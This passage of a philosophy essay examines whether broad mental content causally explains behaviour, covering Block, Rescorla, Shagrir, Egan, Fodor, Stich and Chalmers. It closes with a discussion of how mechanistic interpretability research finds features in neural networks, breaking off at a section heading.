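The argument from duplicates compares Oscar with someone who has the same brain in different surroundings, a comparison that a critic can reject as far-fetched. Fodor's formality condition raises a similar worry without duplicates. If a computer responds only to the form of its symbols, their meaning seems to play no part in what it does, and if thinking is a kind of computation, the same should be true of people.

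### Block's paradox

Ned Block set out this worry in *Can the mind change the world?* (1990). Figdor (2008), in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, quotes him as listing three claims that all seem true but also seem incompatible:

1. The content of a thought is causally relevant to its effects, including behavior.
2. The content of a thought reduces to the meanings of representations inside the thinker.
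3. The processors inside the thinker respond to the syntactic forms of these representations, not to their meanings.

Block took claim 1 to be common sense and claim 3 to be basic to the idea that the mind is a computer. Claim 2 is a plausible way to fit them together. Figdor gives the example of Socrates, who stayed in jail because he wanted to act justly and believed breaking the laws of Athens would be unjust. If his brain responded only to the forms of its symbols, it is hard to see how the fact that they were about justice could have kept him there.

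Figdor states the paradox as a short argument. Internal processors respond to syntax, not meaning. A representation's causally efficacious properties are the ones that internal processors respond to, so its meaning is not causally efficacious. She points out that this argument would rule out a causal role for narrow content as well as broad content.

Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, discuss a version with a stronger conclusion, which they call the sensitivity argument. It infers that content is causally irrelevant from the premise that computations are not sensitive to content. This is a large step, because a property can matter to an effect without producing it, as the unlatched garden gate does.

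Philosophers who defend the premise often add that syntax can track meaning. For example, a program that derives "P" from "P and Q" never derives a falsehood from a truth. This helps explain how a machine could reason sensibly, but it doesn't show that meaning has any effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* illustrates the problem with a car's shadow. The shadow moves along the road in a regular way, but its position now does not influence its position a second later.

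### Changing what a symbol means

Michael Rescorla rejects the premise that computations never respond to meaning. In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012), he builds on Block's discussion and uses an interventionist theory of causal relevance, so he asks what else changes when someone changes a state's content.

Rescorla explains the test in an interview, 3:16 AM's *Bayesian Models*, where he separates two ways of having content. Digital computers usually have derived intentionality, meaning that their states are about something only because people interpret them that way. When a shopkeeper who has been adding prices in euros on a calculator switches to dollars, the numbers on the screen stand for something else, but the calculator adds them exactly as before. He agrees with the usual view that meaning is causally irrelevant to the steps of such a system.

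People have original intentionality. Rescorla's thoughts are about water partly because of how they work in his mind and how he interacts with the world, not because an observer decided that they are. Suppose someone manipulates him into wanting orange juice instead of water. The manipulation must also change his mental representations, and he will behave differently, perhaps walking to the refrigerator instead of the sink. Changing the content changes the behavior, so the content is causally relevant by the interventionist test.

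The table compares these cases with the one that matters most for broad content.

| What we change | Does the content change? | Does the internal state change? | Do the movements change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper's reading of the calculator, from euros to dollars | yes | no | no |
| Rescorla's desire, from water to orange juice | yes | yes | yes |
| The liquid around Oscar since birth, from H2O to XYZ | yes | no | no |

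As with the pump's register when the pool dries out, the change to orange juice alters the internal state along with the content, so the internal state alone may explain the change in behavior. Rescorla replies that we shouldn't think of a mental representation as a meaningless symbol that is later given a meaning. He points out that the definition of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, doesn't require its symbols to be meaningless shapes. A mental symbol might be the symbol it is partly because it represents water. Replacing it with a symbol for orange juice would then be a single change, rather than separate changes to the internal state and the content.

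Rescorla adds that much of cognitive science has no use for formal symbols. For example, psychologists explain how we see an object's size by saying that the visual system estimates it from the image on the retina and the object's distance. They identify these estimates by what they represent.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that syntax causes behavior and meaning has no effect, because it removes the separate layer of syntax. But we can still describe the electrical and chemical events in Rescorla's neurons that take him to the sink, and a duplicate with XYZ in his tap would go through the same events.

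Rescorla argues that Twin Earth cases do not defeat his view, and interventionism allows this because a cause doesn't have to make a difference under every change. Heating water from 20°C to 30°C won't make it boil, but temperature is still causally relevant to boiling. Similarly, content can be causally relevant to behavior even though switching from H2O to XYZ doesn't change behavior. However, the changes in content that do affect behavior all seem to involve a change in internal state. Rescorla's reply therefore works better against Block's worry, which was about content of any kind, than against the argument from duplicates, which is about the part of content that depends on the surroundings.

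The pump controller also suggests that the distinction between original and derived intentionality is not quite the one that matters for whether content affects a computation. On the causal-informational approach, the controller's register is about the pool where the engineers put the sensor, whatever anyone thinks. If they move the sensor to another pool, the register is about that pool instead, but the controller still responds to a 1 in the same way. So a state can have content without an interpreter, and we can still change that content without affecting the controller's next step.

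### Is neural structure intrinsic?

Figdor asks why a processor should be able to respond to syntax but not to meaning. Fodor's answer was that syntax is like the shape of a key, and a key's shape determines the locks it opens. Figdor thinks this conflates two kinds of syntax. One kind consists of grammatical roles, such as being a noun, and the rules for combining symbols. The other consists of physical features, such as being a certain pattern of neural activity, and only these correspond to the shape of the key. Grammatical roles affect what happens in the brain only because physical features realize them.

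Figdor says that if that is enough for grammatical roles to have causal effects, it should be enough for meanings too, provided that meanings also depend on neural structure. Critics assume that neural structure is intrinsic, meaning the brain could have the same structure in any surroundings, so they deny that broad contents depend on it. Figdor argues that we have no good scientific reason to accept this assumption.

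She argues in part that philosophers confuse being intrinsic with being internal, which is only a matter of location. A mosquito bite is in the skin but isn't intrinsic. Some neural structures might likewise be inside the head but be the structures they are partly because of the thinker's environment. For example, neuroscientists might classify a group of cells as an edge detector because edges in the world normally make those cells fire.

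If broad contents supervened on structures of this kind, Oscar and his twin would differ in neural structure as well as in content, and the argument against broad content would lose a premise. Figdor concludes only that a computational theory of the mind is compatible with contents being causally efficacious, and that whether they are is an empirical question. She leaves aside the exclusion argument.

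Figdor is right that being in the head doesn't make a state intrinsic. But a critic can grant that some brain states are extrinsic and still doubt that their extrinsic properties have any effect. Suppose two edge detectors are exactly alike, but one developed in a world of stone walls and the other in a world of convincing holograms. We could put them in different categories, but if the brain computes locally, they would have the same effect on the next group of cells.

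Figdor could answer that a property can be efficacious even if it makes no difference between duplicates. But this reply denies step 5 of the argument from duplicates, which philosophers could do whether or not neuroscientists ever classify neural structures by their surroundings.

### One gate, two computations

Harbecke and Shagrir accept, at least for the sake of argument, that computations do not respond to content, but they deny that this makes content causally irrelevant. They argue from computational indeterminacy. A single physical state can realize more than one formalism, so one device can count as carrying out more than one computation.

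Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* gives an example using logic gates, the small circuits that make up digital computers. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Shagrir's gate works with voltages between 0 and 10. Its output is above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, below 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5 volts, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise.

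To treat this circuit as a logic gate, we have to decide which voltages count as 1. The table shows two ways of doing this for six pairs of sample voltages.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If only voltages above 5 count as 1 | If all voltages above 2.5 count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 2 and 8 | 4 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
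| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 4 and 8 | 4 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

In the third column, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit is an AND gate. In the last column, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same circuit is an OR gate.

Shagrir replies to the objection that the circuit really has a single, more detailed structure with three voltage levels. He says that when we ask what a system computes, we care only about the structure that underlies its task. He pairs this gate with a second one. Together they add two digits if only voltages above 5 count as 1. If all voltages above 2.5 count as 1, both gates are OR gates and the device doesn't add. If you and I both used such devices for addition, and mine turned out to have only two voltage levels, we would still say that our devices perform the same computation.

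Shagrir argues that some aspect of the content of the system's states determines which structure underlies the task. Suppose the inputs come from smoke detectors in two rooms, and any voltage above 2.5 represents smoke. An output above 2.5 then represents smoke in at least one room, and the circuit works as an OR gate. In a bank vault, a voltage above 5 might represent that a manager has turned her key. An output above 5 then represents that both managers have turned their keys, and the same circuit works as an AND gate.

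This suggests how content could matter even though no step responds to it. The content of the voltages helps determine which computation the circuit performs, and that computation helps explain what the alarm or the vault does. Harbecke and Shagrir remain neutral about how higher-level causes relate to physical ones. Their reply requires computational properties to be causally relevant in some way, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks the exclusion argument rules this out.

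It is also doubtful that content explains why the alarm sounds. If the inputs are 2 and 8 volts, the output is 4 volts in both the alarm and the vault. The alarm sounds because its bell rings above 2.5 volts, and the vault stays shut because its lock needs more than 5. These thresholds are local facts about the bell and the lock, and they explain why the OR description is the useful one for the alarm.

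Shagrir replies to proposals of this kind that we can extend the indeterminacy to the whole system, for example by also grouping the states of the bell in different ways. This is a good reply if we want to know what the whole system computes, but it is less helpful if we want to know why the bell rang, because we have then already chosen the effect to explain.

Even if content determines the computation, very different contents can determine the same computation. Shagrir himself denies that specific contents, such as being green, are part of a computational description. If a circuit on Earth works as an OR gate for signals about H2O, its copy on Twin Earth presumably works as one for signals about XYZ. Shagrir thinks duplicates might compute different things if their tasks were different enough, as when identical components serve vision in one creature and hearing in another. The tasks of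 Oscar and his twin do not differ in this way.

### Is content a gloss?

Frances Egan gives content a smaller role. She thinks it connects an internal process with the surroundings. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she distinguishes the mathematical content of a state from its cognitive content. For example, a state in someone's brain might have a pair of numbers as its mathematical content and the location of a cup as its cognitive content.

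One of her examples is a theory by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise of how people reach for things. On this theory, the brain first works out where the hand is, using information about the angles of the joints. Next it subtracts the location of the hand from the location of the target:

location of target − location of hand = difference vector

Finally, it converts the difference vector into changes in joint angles. Suppose a cup is 25 cm to the right of a reference point and 30 cm in front of it, and the hand is 10 cm to the right and 20 cm in front. The difference vector is then (25 − 10, 30 − 20), or 15 cm to the right and 10 cm forward.

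Egan points out that a sailor could use the same subtraction to find buried treasure, if he knew where the treasure and his ship were relative to his home port. The mathematical description doesn't mention hands, cups or ships. She thinks this is one of its strengths, since it shows that the brain belongs to a well-understood class of devices.

According to Egan, saying that a state represents the location of the cup is a gloss on the theory, not part of the theory proper. The gloss relates the mathematics to our original question of how people manage to grasp things. In an earlier paper, *Individualism Computation and Perceptual Content*, she compared the role of such contents to that of models in the physical sciences.

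Noam Chomsky goes further and treats talk of what internal states represent as informal motivation that has no place in a science of the mind. Egan thinks this goes too far. If we drop content altogether, we can say that a brain subtracts vectors, but we can't explain how someone reaches for a cup.

On Egan's view, content therefore has some explanatory relevance, but it isn't a cause that the theory would otherwise have missed. Heemskerk (2025) notes in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* that Egan's theory proper also includes facts about which internal states reliably vary with which things in the environment under normal conditions. One such fact is part of the reason the working pump succeeds in all six layouts.

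### Shagrir and Egan on a robot arm

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir argues that Egan can't easily keep content out of the theory proper. Egan holds that computational structures are as real as written texts or maps. But if content helps determine what a system computes, and content is only a gloss, then what the system computes is partly a gloss too.

He imagines a gate, S, that connects two pressure sensors to a robot arm. Its output is high if either input is high, and low otherwise. Pressure on one side of the arm's grasping surface is represented by a high voltage in one set-up and a low voltage in the other. The arm moves when the output has the voltage that represents pressure at the inputs.

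| Left input | Right input | Output | If high represents pressure | If low represents pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | no pressure, arm stays still | pressure on both sides, arm moves |
| low | high | high | pressure on the right, arm moves | pressure on the left, arm stays still |
| high | low | high | pressure on the left, arm moves | pressure on the right, arm stays still |
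| high | high | high | pressure on both sides, arm moves | no pressure, arm stays still |

In the first set-up, pressure on either side is enough to move the arm, so we explain its movements by saying that S computes OR. In the second set-up, the arm needs pressure on both sides, so we say that S computes AND. Because S is the same gate in both, Shagrir concludes that something outside S must make the difference, and he thinks the best candidate is what the voltages represent.

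Egan answers in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the facts outside S are causal, not representational. The sensors send different voltages in the two set-ups, and how S responds to each voltage depends on its own causal organization. Together, she says, these facts settle what S computes. We may also say that a voltage represents pressure, but that doesn't explain the arm's movement.

Egan seems right that an engineer could predict every movement of the arm from the wiring. Shagrir could reply that, on the causal-informational approach, the wiring gives the voltages their content, since a high voltage represents pressure because pressure produces it. In that case, they agree about which facts explain the movement and disagree about whether to call them facts about content.

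To decide between them, we need two systems with the same wiring but different contents, such as the pump controllers on Earth and Twin Earth. Their wiring is no reason to say that they compute different functions, and the difference between water and XYZ doesn't seem to be one either. This supports Egan, at least for broad contents that differ only in the way these do.

### Contents that researchers cannot choose freely

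Heemskerk tries to show that content is sometimes part of the theory proper even by Egan's standards. He takes her to require that scientists classify internal states partly by their contents, and that those contents be determined by a natural relation rather than by a researcher's choice of what to emphasize.

Egan thinks cognitive scientists' use of content meets neither requirement. For example, a researcher might say that activity in part of the brain represents faces, although the same activity may also vary with face-like shapes, or with two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, the researcher picks "face" because readers care about how people recognize faces.

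Heemskerk argues that a study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao (2017) is an exception. He says that the contents of the neural states depend on what the cells encode and what the system can decode from them, not on what would interest readers. Suppose some cells respond differently to two faces that both contain two dots above a curved line, and later stages use this difference to tell the faces apart. Then "two dots above a curved line" would be the wrong description of what the cells represent, even if a researcher preferred it.

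Heemskerk's test for the classification requirement is that changing a state's content must change the system itself, either in what it does (for example, how well it recognizes faces) or in how it does it. He argues that the contents in the face study pass this test. He adds that the mathematical function Egan relies on can also vary with the surroundings, because cells may adjust their responses and compute something else if the brain starts to receive a different range of inputs.

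This is a strong reply to the charge that researchers choose contents merely to suit their readers. Heemskerk applies it only to some studies, and he treats the two requirements as necessary but not sufficient for content to be explanatory. Egan could also answer that the relations he describes, between cells and the faces they respond to, already belong to her theory proper as facts about what varies with what.

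His test also doesn't show that the kind of content that differs between duplicates matters. On a planet where faces looked like ours but were made of a different kind of flesh, a duplicate of one of us would represent those faces instead of ours, but she would tell them apart as well as we do and by the same steps.

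## Could narrow content or syntax explain behavior instead?

Oscar and his twin reach for their glasses in the same way, so whatever moves their arms seems to be something they have in common. Philosophers who reject broad content as an explanation of behavior usually turn to narrow content, or to the syntax alone of the states in people's heads.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, Gabriel Segal argues for narrow content from thoughts about things that don't exist. Witches don't exist, so they can't give anyone's thoughts their content in the way that H2O is supposed to give Oscar's thoughts theirs. Yet a man who thinks his neighbor is a witch may cross the street to avoid her, and he would do this whether or not there were witches. Segal suspects that thoughts about water also explain behavior through a content that the surroundings don't fix.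 An externalist can answer that people build the idea of a witch out of other ideas, such as women and magic, some of which may be broad.

### Fodor's function

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor accepted that everyday content is broad, but his tests for causal powers had convinced him that psychologists could not use broad content. He therefore tried to construct narrow content from it. As Stich explains, Fodor started with the ordinary content of a thought and removed whatever the surroundings contribute. This leaves a function that assigns one broad content to each context.

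Call the function for the pump controller f. When the register holds a 1,

f(Earth) = there is H2O at the sensor

f(Twin Earth) = there is XYZ at the sensor

Both controllers have this function, because each would represent H2O in the Earth context and XYZ in the other. So they have the same narrow content. On the teleological view, the context must include the engineers' purpose as well as the location, because the swapped controller still represents XYZ on Earth.

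The thought "I am cold" is another familiar case. Carruthers says that, for defenders of narrow content, it has the same sense whoever thinks it, though it may be true when one person thinks it and false when another does.

Fodor wrote that "narrow contents aren't semantically evaluable", meaning that they are neither true nor false, but he also wrote that they are evaluable relative to a context. Both remarks fit the register. The register's narrow content, the function f, is neither true nor false, but f and Earth together yield a claim that is true if there is H2O at the sensor. Some philosophers doubt that anything without truth conditions of its own is really content. Stich leaves that question to others because he thinks narrow content has a worse problem.

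Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, adds that a set of pairs of contexts and contents cannot be in anyone's head. Only the state that has this set as its content is in the head. So f, like the register's broad content, does not drive the controller's circuit. The advantage of f is that it never differs between duplicates.

### Saying what the twins share

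The narrow content that Oscar and his twin share is hard to state. It can't be that water is wet, because the twin has no thoughts about water, and it can't be that XYZ is wet, because Oscar has none about XYZ. Fodor conceded that we can't express a narrow content directly. He thought we could only "sneak up on" it by mentioning a sentence that both men would use.

Stich thinks Fodor conceded too much. He introduces a predicate with square brackets, "believes that [water is wet]", which applies to everyone who believes that water is wet and to all their duplicates. This has an odd result. Suppose most pots are aluminum in the south of a country and molybdenum in the north, where people call molybdenum "aluminum". Two duplicates named Sam, one in each region, say "Pots are typically made of aluminum." Each believes both that [pots are typically made of aluminum] and that [pots are typically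 made of molybdenum]. Stich finds this unsurprising because the brackets widen each predicate, and widened predicates may overlap.

Both methods rely on broad content. Fodor's function has broad contents as its outputs, and Stich's brackets start from ordinary belief reports. Carruthers calls Fodor's narrow content "entirely parasitic upon wide content". This reliance may be harmless if broad content is only used to identify a state. Carruthers gives the example of Big Ben, which we can identify as the clock tower next to the Houses of Parliament, even though it would survive if someone demolished Parliament.

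Carruthers also denies that we must be able to state every content after the word "that". Suppose a man hallucinates a cat and thinks, "That cat is lost." We can't report this as a thought about the cat in his office, since he could have forgotten where he is, or about the cat that is causing his experiences, since a small child could have the same kind of thought without the concept of an experience. Some philosophers conclude that the man has no such thought, but Carruthers concludes that our reports are not a good guide to which thoughts there are. This seems right, but defenders of narrow content then need some other way to tell when two people share a thought.

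### Stich's syntactic theory

Stich proposed in 1983 that psychologists leave content out of their explanations. On his theory, each mental state is a brain state, and we can map these states onto the sentences of a formal language so that causal relations among the states match formal relations among the sentences. Suppose one of Oscar's neural states corresponds to "P", another to "if P then Q", and the two together tend to produce a third that corresponds to "Q". In a stranger's brain, different neural states might correspond to the same sentences. A law about how people get from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" would cover both people without mentioning what "P" is about.

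A state's syntax, in this sense, depends on how the state interacts with others in the same system, so it is not a shape that we could see by examining the state alone. By Stich's "skinny" standard, two states have the same syntax if they interact in the same way with other internal states. The "fat" standard, which he prefers, also requires that they have basically the same causal connections with stimuli and behavior. Duplicates always share their fat syntax, since they have the same internal causal connections.

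The four pump controllers show how this differs from Fodor's proposal. The table uses the causal-informational approach to content, and A and B stand for two fat syntactic types.

| Controller | Broad content when liquid is present | Narrow content | Fat syntax | Probe when the tank is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth original | water | f | A | extends |
| Earth inverted | water | f | A | extends |
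| Earth lamp | water | f | B | stays in |
| Twin Earth original | XYZ | f | A | extends |

Fat syntax sorts the controllers exactly as their movements do, but the function f groups the lamp controller with the others, because its register would also represent H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. The comparison unfairly favors fat syntax, which types a state partly by its effects on movement. Like the functional property that these three controllers share, fat syntax therefore explains little about why the probe came out.

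### Too coarse or too fine?

Stich's main objection to narrow content is that it groups together too many different states. He considers Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. If a trusted friend told either of them that there was a fat cat in the room, they would believe it. They would then share this broad belief, so by Stich's bracket definition they would also share the narrow belief. But many sights and sounds that could give Stich this belief could not give it to Keller, so the two states differ in fat syntax. People who reason well and people who reason badly can also share a belief but draw different conclusions from it. Stich argues that if the mind works by syntax, many true generalizations about it will depend on distinctions that narrow content ignores.

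Kenneth Taylor replied that Fodor's function may draw these distinctions. Suppose one pump controller detects liquid with a float and another by testing whether it conducts electricity. Beside a pool of water, both controllers' registers represent water. Beside a pool of oil, which hardly conducts electricity, only the float controller's register would respond. So the two registers have different functions from contexts to broad contents, even though Stich's brackets would group them together. Keller and Stich might differ in the same way.

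Stich answers that it is unclear what putting him in Keller's context would involve, and whether he would need her disabilities or her life history. He adds that if the function separates him from Keller, it will probably also separate him from people who differ from him less, until perhaps only duplicates share a narrow content.

This is a good answer, but it also creates a problem for fat syntax. No two people have exactly the same causal connections between stimuli, beliefs and behavior. Stich requires only that the connections be "basically" the same, so someone has to decide how much similarity is enough. Aydede (1998), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, argues that the syntactic theory has the same structure as theories that define narrow content by causal role, and so has the same problems. One is holism, where a state's type depends on its connections with all the thinker's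 other states, so a difference in any of those connections changes the type. Aydede also argues that psychologists would need to describe states by their content at least when they start building a theory, before they know which syntactic types to look for.

Another problem arises if Keller and Stich are both allergic to cats. Each leaves the room on learning that there is a cat in it. "People who are allergic to cats and believe there is one in the room tend to leave" covers them both, but their beliefs have different fat syntax, so Stich would need two laws. He could reply that their behavior differs in other ways, since he would look around for the cat and she wouldn't. So the right grouping seems to depend on whether we want to explain the leaving or the looking, and neither syntax nor content is best for both.

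### Why Fodor gave up narrow content

In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor decided that psychology needs only broad content. He still thought the mind works by computation, but he now denied that computational states must guarantee a particular content. He compared requiring this to expecting that "one's having ears should somehow guarantee that one has siblings."

In *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, Brook and Stainton (1997) report that Fodor required only that content and computation go together reliably in our world and in worlds with similar laws. For example, looking like a dollar bill and being one go together reliably, despite some counterfeits, because the police catch counterfeiters. Psychological laws have exceptions anyway, so a few unsystematic mismatches would do no harm.

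Fodor then had to show that twin cases are rare. He argued that the original case is impossible under the laws of nature, since no substance could have a different chemistry and behave just like water. He admitted that other cases happen, as with the two minerals people call "jade", but he regarded these as accidents. A psychology of broad content would miss any generalizations the twins share, which he dismissed as spurious.

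Brook and Stainton complain that Fodor promised a mechanism that keeps content and computation together, but for twin cases he only explained why none is needed. They compare this to saying that a mechanism keeps elephants off Lake Ontario. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute his main claim if twin cases are rare. They also think he underrated narrow content, because it seems to us that our thoughts would stay the same wherever we were.

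Twin cases are not rare among simple devices. A manufacturer might sell identical float switches to a dairy and a fuel depot. If a switch's content depends on the liquid it normally responds to, the dairy's switch represents milk and the depot's represents fuel, although both have the same local states. Fodor's answer is more plausible for people, who can taste, smell and ask questions.

Even for people, a reliable connection isn't enough to make broad content a cause of movement, just as a coin's value doesn't help produce its sound. So Fodor's change of mind supports the claim that psychologists can state useful laws about broad content, but it leaves open whether that content helps cause behavior.

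### Did he really give it up?

Aydede argues that Fodor's new theory brought narrow content back under another name. On that theory, the content of a mental symbol depends on what would cause it under the laws of nature, not on what has caused it so far. This is how Fodor explains thoughts about unicorns, which have never caused anything.

Aydede imagines two communities in different parts of a forest, long before modern chemistry. One has only H2O and the other has only XYZ, which he assumes for the sake of argument is possible. Smith lives in one community and his twin in the other. They have the same dispositions, so each would apply his "water" symbol to either liquid. It seems to follow that both symbols mean "H2O or XYZ". Duplicates would always share this content, and it depends on their internal dispositions, as Fodor's old function did.

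Fodor tried to avoid this result by setting aside liquids that a person could never reach. Aydede points out that unicorns are out of reach too. He also asks what we should say if only a taboo kept a community from crossing a mountain pass, or if its descendants learned to cross it twenty generations later. In personal communication, Fodor replied that only some facts about what would happen bear on a law, and that he didn't have to say which. That leaves Aydede's question unanswered. Aydede thinks the result may be welcome, since it could accommodate both internalist and externalist intuitions.

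### Content for someone at the center

In "Some Content Is Narrow" (1993), Jackson and Pettit argued for narrow content from the role that content plays in explaining behavior, rather than by trying to find a belief report that is true of all duplicates. This fits their program model, since we can drop the part of Oscar's belief that distinguishes water from XYZ and keep a property he shares with his twin. But to call that property content, and not just a causal role, we need to say how it represents the world.

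Chalmers proposes that a thought has two kinds of content, one broad and one narrow, an approach he shares with David Lewis and Frank Jackson. In *Narrow Content*, Chalmers describes narrow content as a function from centered worlds to the things a thought picks out. A centered world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. The narrow content of "water" maps a world centered on Earth to H2O and a world centered on Twin Earth to XYZ. It works roughly like the description "the clear, drinkable liquid in my environment", though the thinker need not have any such description in mind.

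Chalmers's narrow content looks like Fodor's function, but it can give whole thoughts truth conditions that duplicates share. Oscar's thought that there is water in his glass is true at every centered world where the glass in front of the marked person holds the clear, drinkable liquid of that person's surroundings. His twin's thought is true at the same centered worlds. Each man is thirsty and takes himself to be someone with such a glass, which makes it reasonable for him to reach for it. So Chalmers's narrow content explains the reaching as a reasonable action, whereas Stich's syntax gives only its cause.

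### Mirror Man

In *Reply to Speaks* (2021), Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne say Chalmers's program is "widely regarded as the best hope" for narrow content, though they reject narrow content themselves. They argued in a 2018 book that no narrow content serves the purposes philosophers want it for, and they summarize the argument in *Précis of narrow content* (2020). They point out that we can easily assign thoughts a content that duplicates share, since we could assign the same content to every thought. The question is whether any such assignment also meets some interesting condition, such as giving thoughts the right truth values.

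Twins in the same world can have matching thoughts of which only one is true, so a function that takes only worlds as inputs can't give the right truth values. Adding the thinker as an input isn't enough. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne describe Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats forever, so she has matching thoughts at different times, some true and some false. Adding times as well gives us Chalmers's centered worlds, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's main example, Mirror Man, is meant to show that even these inputs aren't enough.

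Mirror Man is perfectly symmetrical from left to right, and so are his thoughts. He seems to see the philosopher Kit Fine on each side of him. The figure on his left is Fine, but the one on his right is a waxwork. With each half of his brain he thinks, "That is human." The two thoughts match in every internal respect, so any narrow content must be the same for both. They also belong to the same person at the same time, so they have the same centered world. But the thought about Fine is true and the one about the waxwork is false.

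We could add the thought itself as another input. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply that this makes the task too easy, because we could then give every thought the same content and let the input account for every difference between them. They also argue that narrow content can't explain which thoughts are knowable without evidence. Mirror Man can know without evidence that if the figure on his left is human, then that same figure is human, but he needs evidence to know that if the figure on his left is human, the one on his right is too.

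Chalmers accepts that the example defeats Lewis's version of centered worlds, but he denies that it supports externalism. He imagines a symmetrical thinker in a symmetrical galaxy. By the same reasoning, the content of this thinker's thoughts would depend on something outside the galaxy, which is implausible. He thinks the example shows that content depends on particular things and not only on their qualities. Mirror Man might think of each figure as whatever is causing *this* experience, and he has two experiences, one of each figure.

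Chalmers acknowledges a drawback to this answer. Oscar and his twin have separate experiences, so contents of this kind differ between them and are not strictly narrow. The argument from duplicates would apply again, since the two men reach in the same way even though their contents differ. A defender could reply that the reaching depends on the pattern the two contents share, not on which particular experience each man has.

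Bourget and Mendelovici (2021) object in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne omit the most important condition, that a thought must actually represent the content assigned to it. This condition rules out the easy assignments. It is reasonable, but it also casts doubt on Fodor's f, since nobody who thinks about water seems to be thinking of a function.

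Other philosophers on both sides of the debate have criticized the argument. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, says that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne fail to distinguish thoughts that involve words like "I" and "that" from thoughts that don't. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five ways to interpret the Mirror Man case and argues that none refutes internalism. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, finds their framework unsuitable but thinks that a more traditional one would strengthen their argument. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne respond to two other critics in *Reply to Bourget and Mendelovici* (2022).

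The example has less force against narrow content as an explanation of movement, which the book treats only briefly. Suppose that each of Mirror Man's thoughts makes him hold out the hand on the same side as the thought, so that both hands go out at the same moment. Since the thoughts have the same effects, a content that they share is just what we would want for explaining his movements, but it can't explain why only his left hand gets a handshake.

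### Do the replacements explain the same things?

To explain the handshake, we have to add that Fine is on the left. The explanation again has two parts, one about the inside and one about the surroundings. With Fodor's function, the two parts together determine the broad content, so we have divided the broad explanation more than we have replaced it.

Syntactic explanations leave out more than explanations by narrow content do. A man puts a bucket over a fire because he believes that the water in it has frozen. Stich could explain the man's movement by a law on which a state of one syntactic type combines with a state of another to produce it. We could predict the action from that law, but we would not see why it was sensible, or what mistake the man had made if the water was already boiling.

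People also use one another's beliefs to find out about the world. If a guide who knows the area believes there is water behind the next hill, a thirsty hiker has a reason to walk there. The hiker could learn nothing about the hill from the syntax of the guide's belief unless she also knew what in the landscape the guide's states usually correlate with. Once she knew that, she would have most of what the causal-informational approach counts as the belief's broad content.

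## Do explanations that cite what a network's features represent face the same problem?

Researchers can record everything that happens in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do for a guide's brain while she thinks about the next hill. A network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, called activations, which a computer works out from earlier layers using a large set of other numbers, called weights. A language model, for example, takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the tokens that did come next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After training, the weights are fixed, and they and the present input determine every number in the calculation, so the network computes locally.

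Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what such networks do by their internal mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the field a strange science. Researchers know every weight and can repeat or alter any step exactly, yet they typically don't know how the network performs its task. The explanations they look for often cite what something inside the network represents, such as a bridge or a square on a game board. If that content is broad, it is missing from the network's arithmetic, just as "H2O" is missing from the pump controller's table.

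### Features and how researchers find them

A feature is an internal unit, direction or pattern of activity that researchers take to represent something. Early studies of image classifiers suggested that single units encode attributes such as red or a vertical edge. Larger networks fit this description less well, and many researchers now think that most features are directions. A direction is a pattern of activity across many units, and it can be present to varying degrees.

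One way to find a feature is to train a probe, a classifier that takes a network's activations and predicts some fact about the input, such as whether a picture shows a cat. Researchers have to choose the fact in advance and know the right answers for the training examples. A sparse autoencoder requires neither. It is a second network that re-encodes a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers then check which inputs make each number nonzero.

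Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the sparse autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues built for the 2024 language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million entries, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One entry was active mainly for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. Amplifying the matching direction in the model made it talk obsessively about the bridge. Chalmers also mentions some weaknesses: just under half of the entries seemed to have a clear interpretation, Claude itself did the interpreting, and other bridges could activate the Golden Gate entry.

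The word "feature" is ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use it for the direction inside the model and sometimes for what the direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction is a vehicle and the bridge is its content. Amplifying the direction is a good way to learn what the vehicle does, but it is less obvious that doing so shows the vehicle is about that bridge.

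### Swapping activations between two runs

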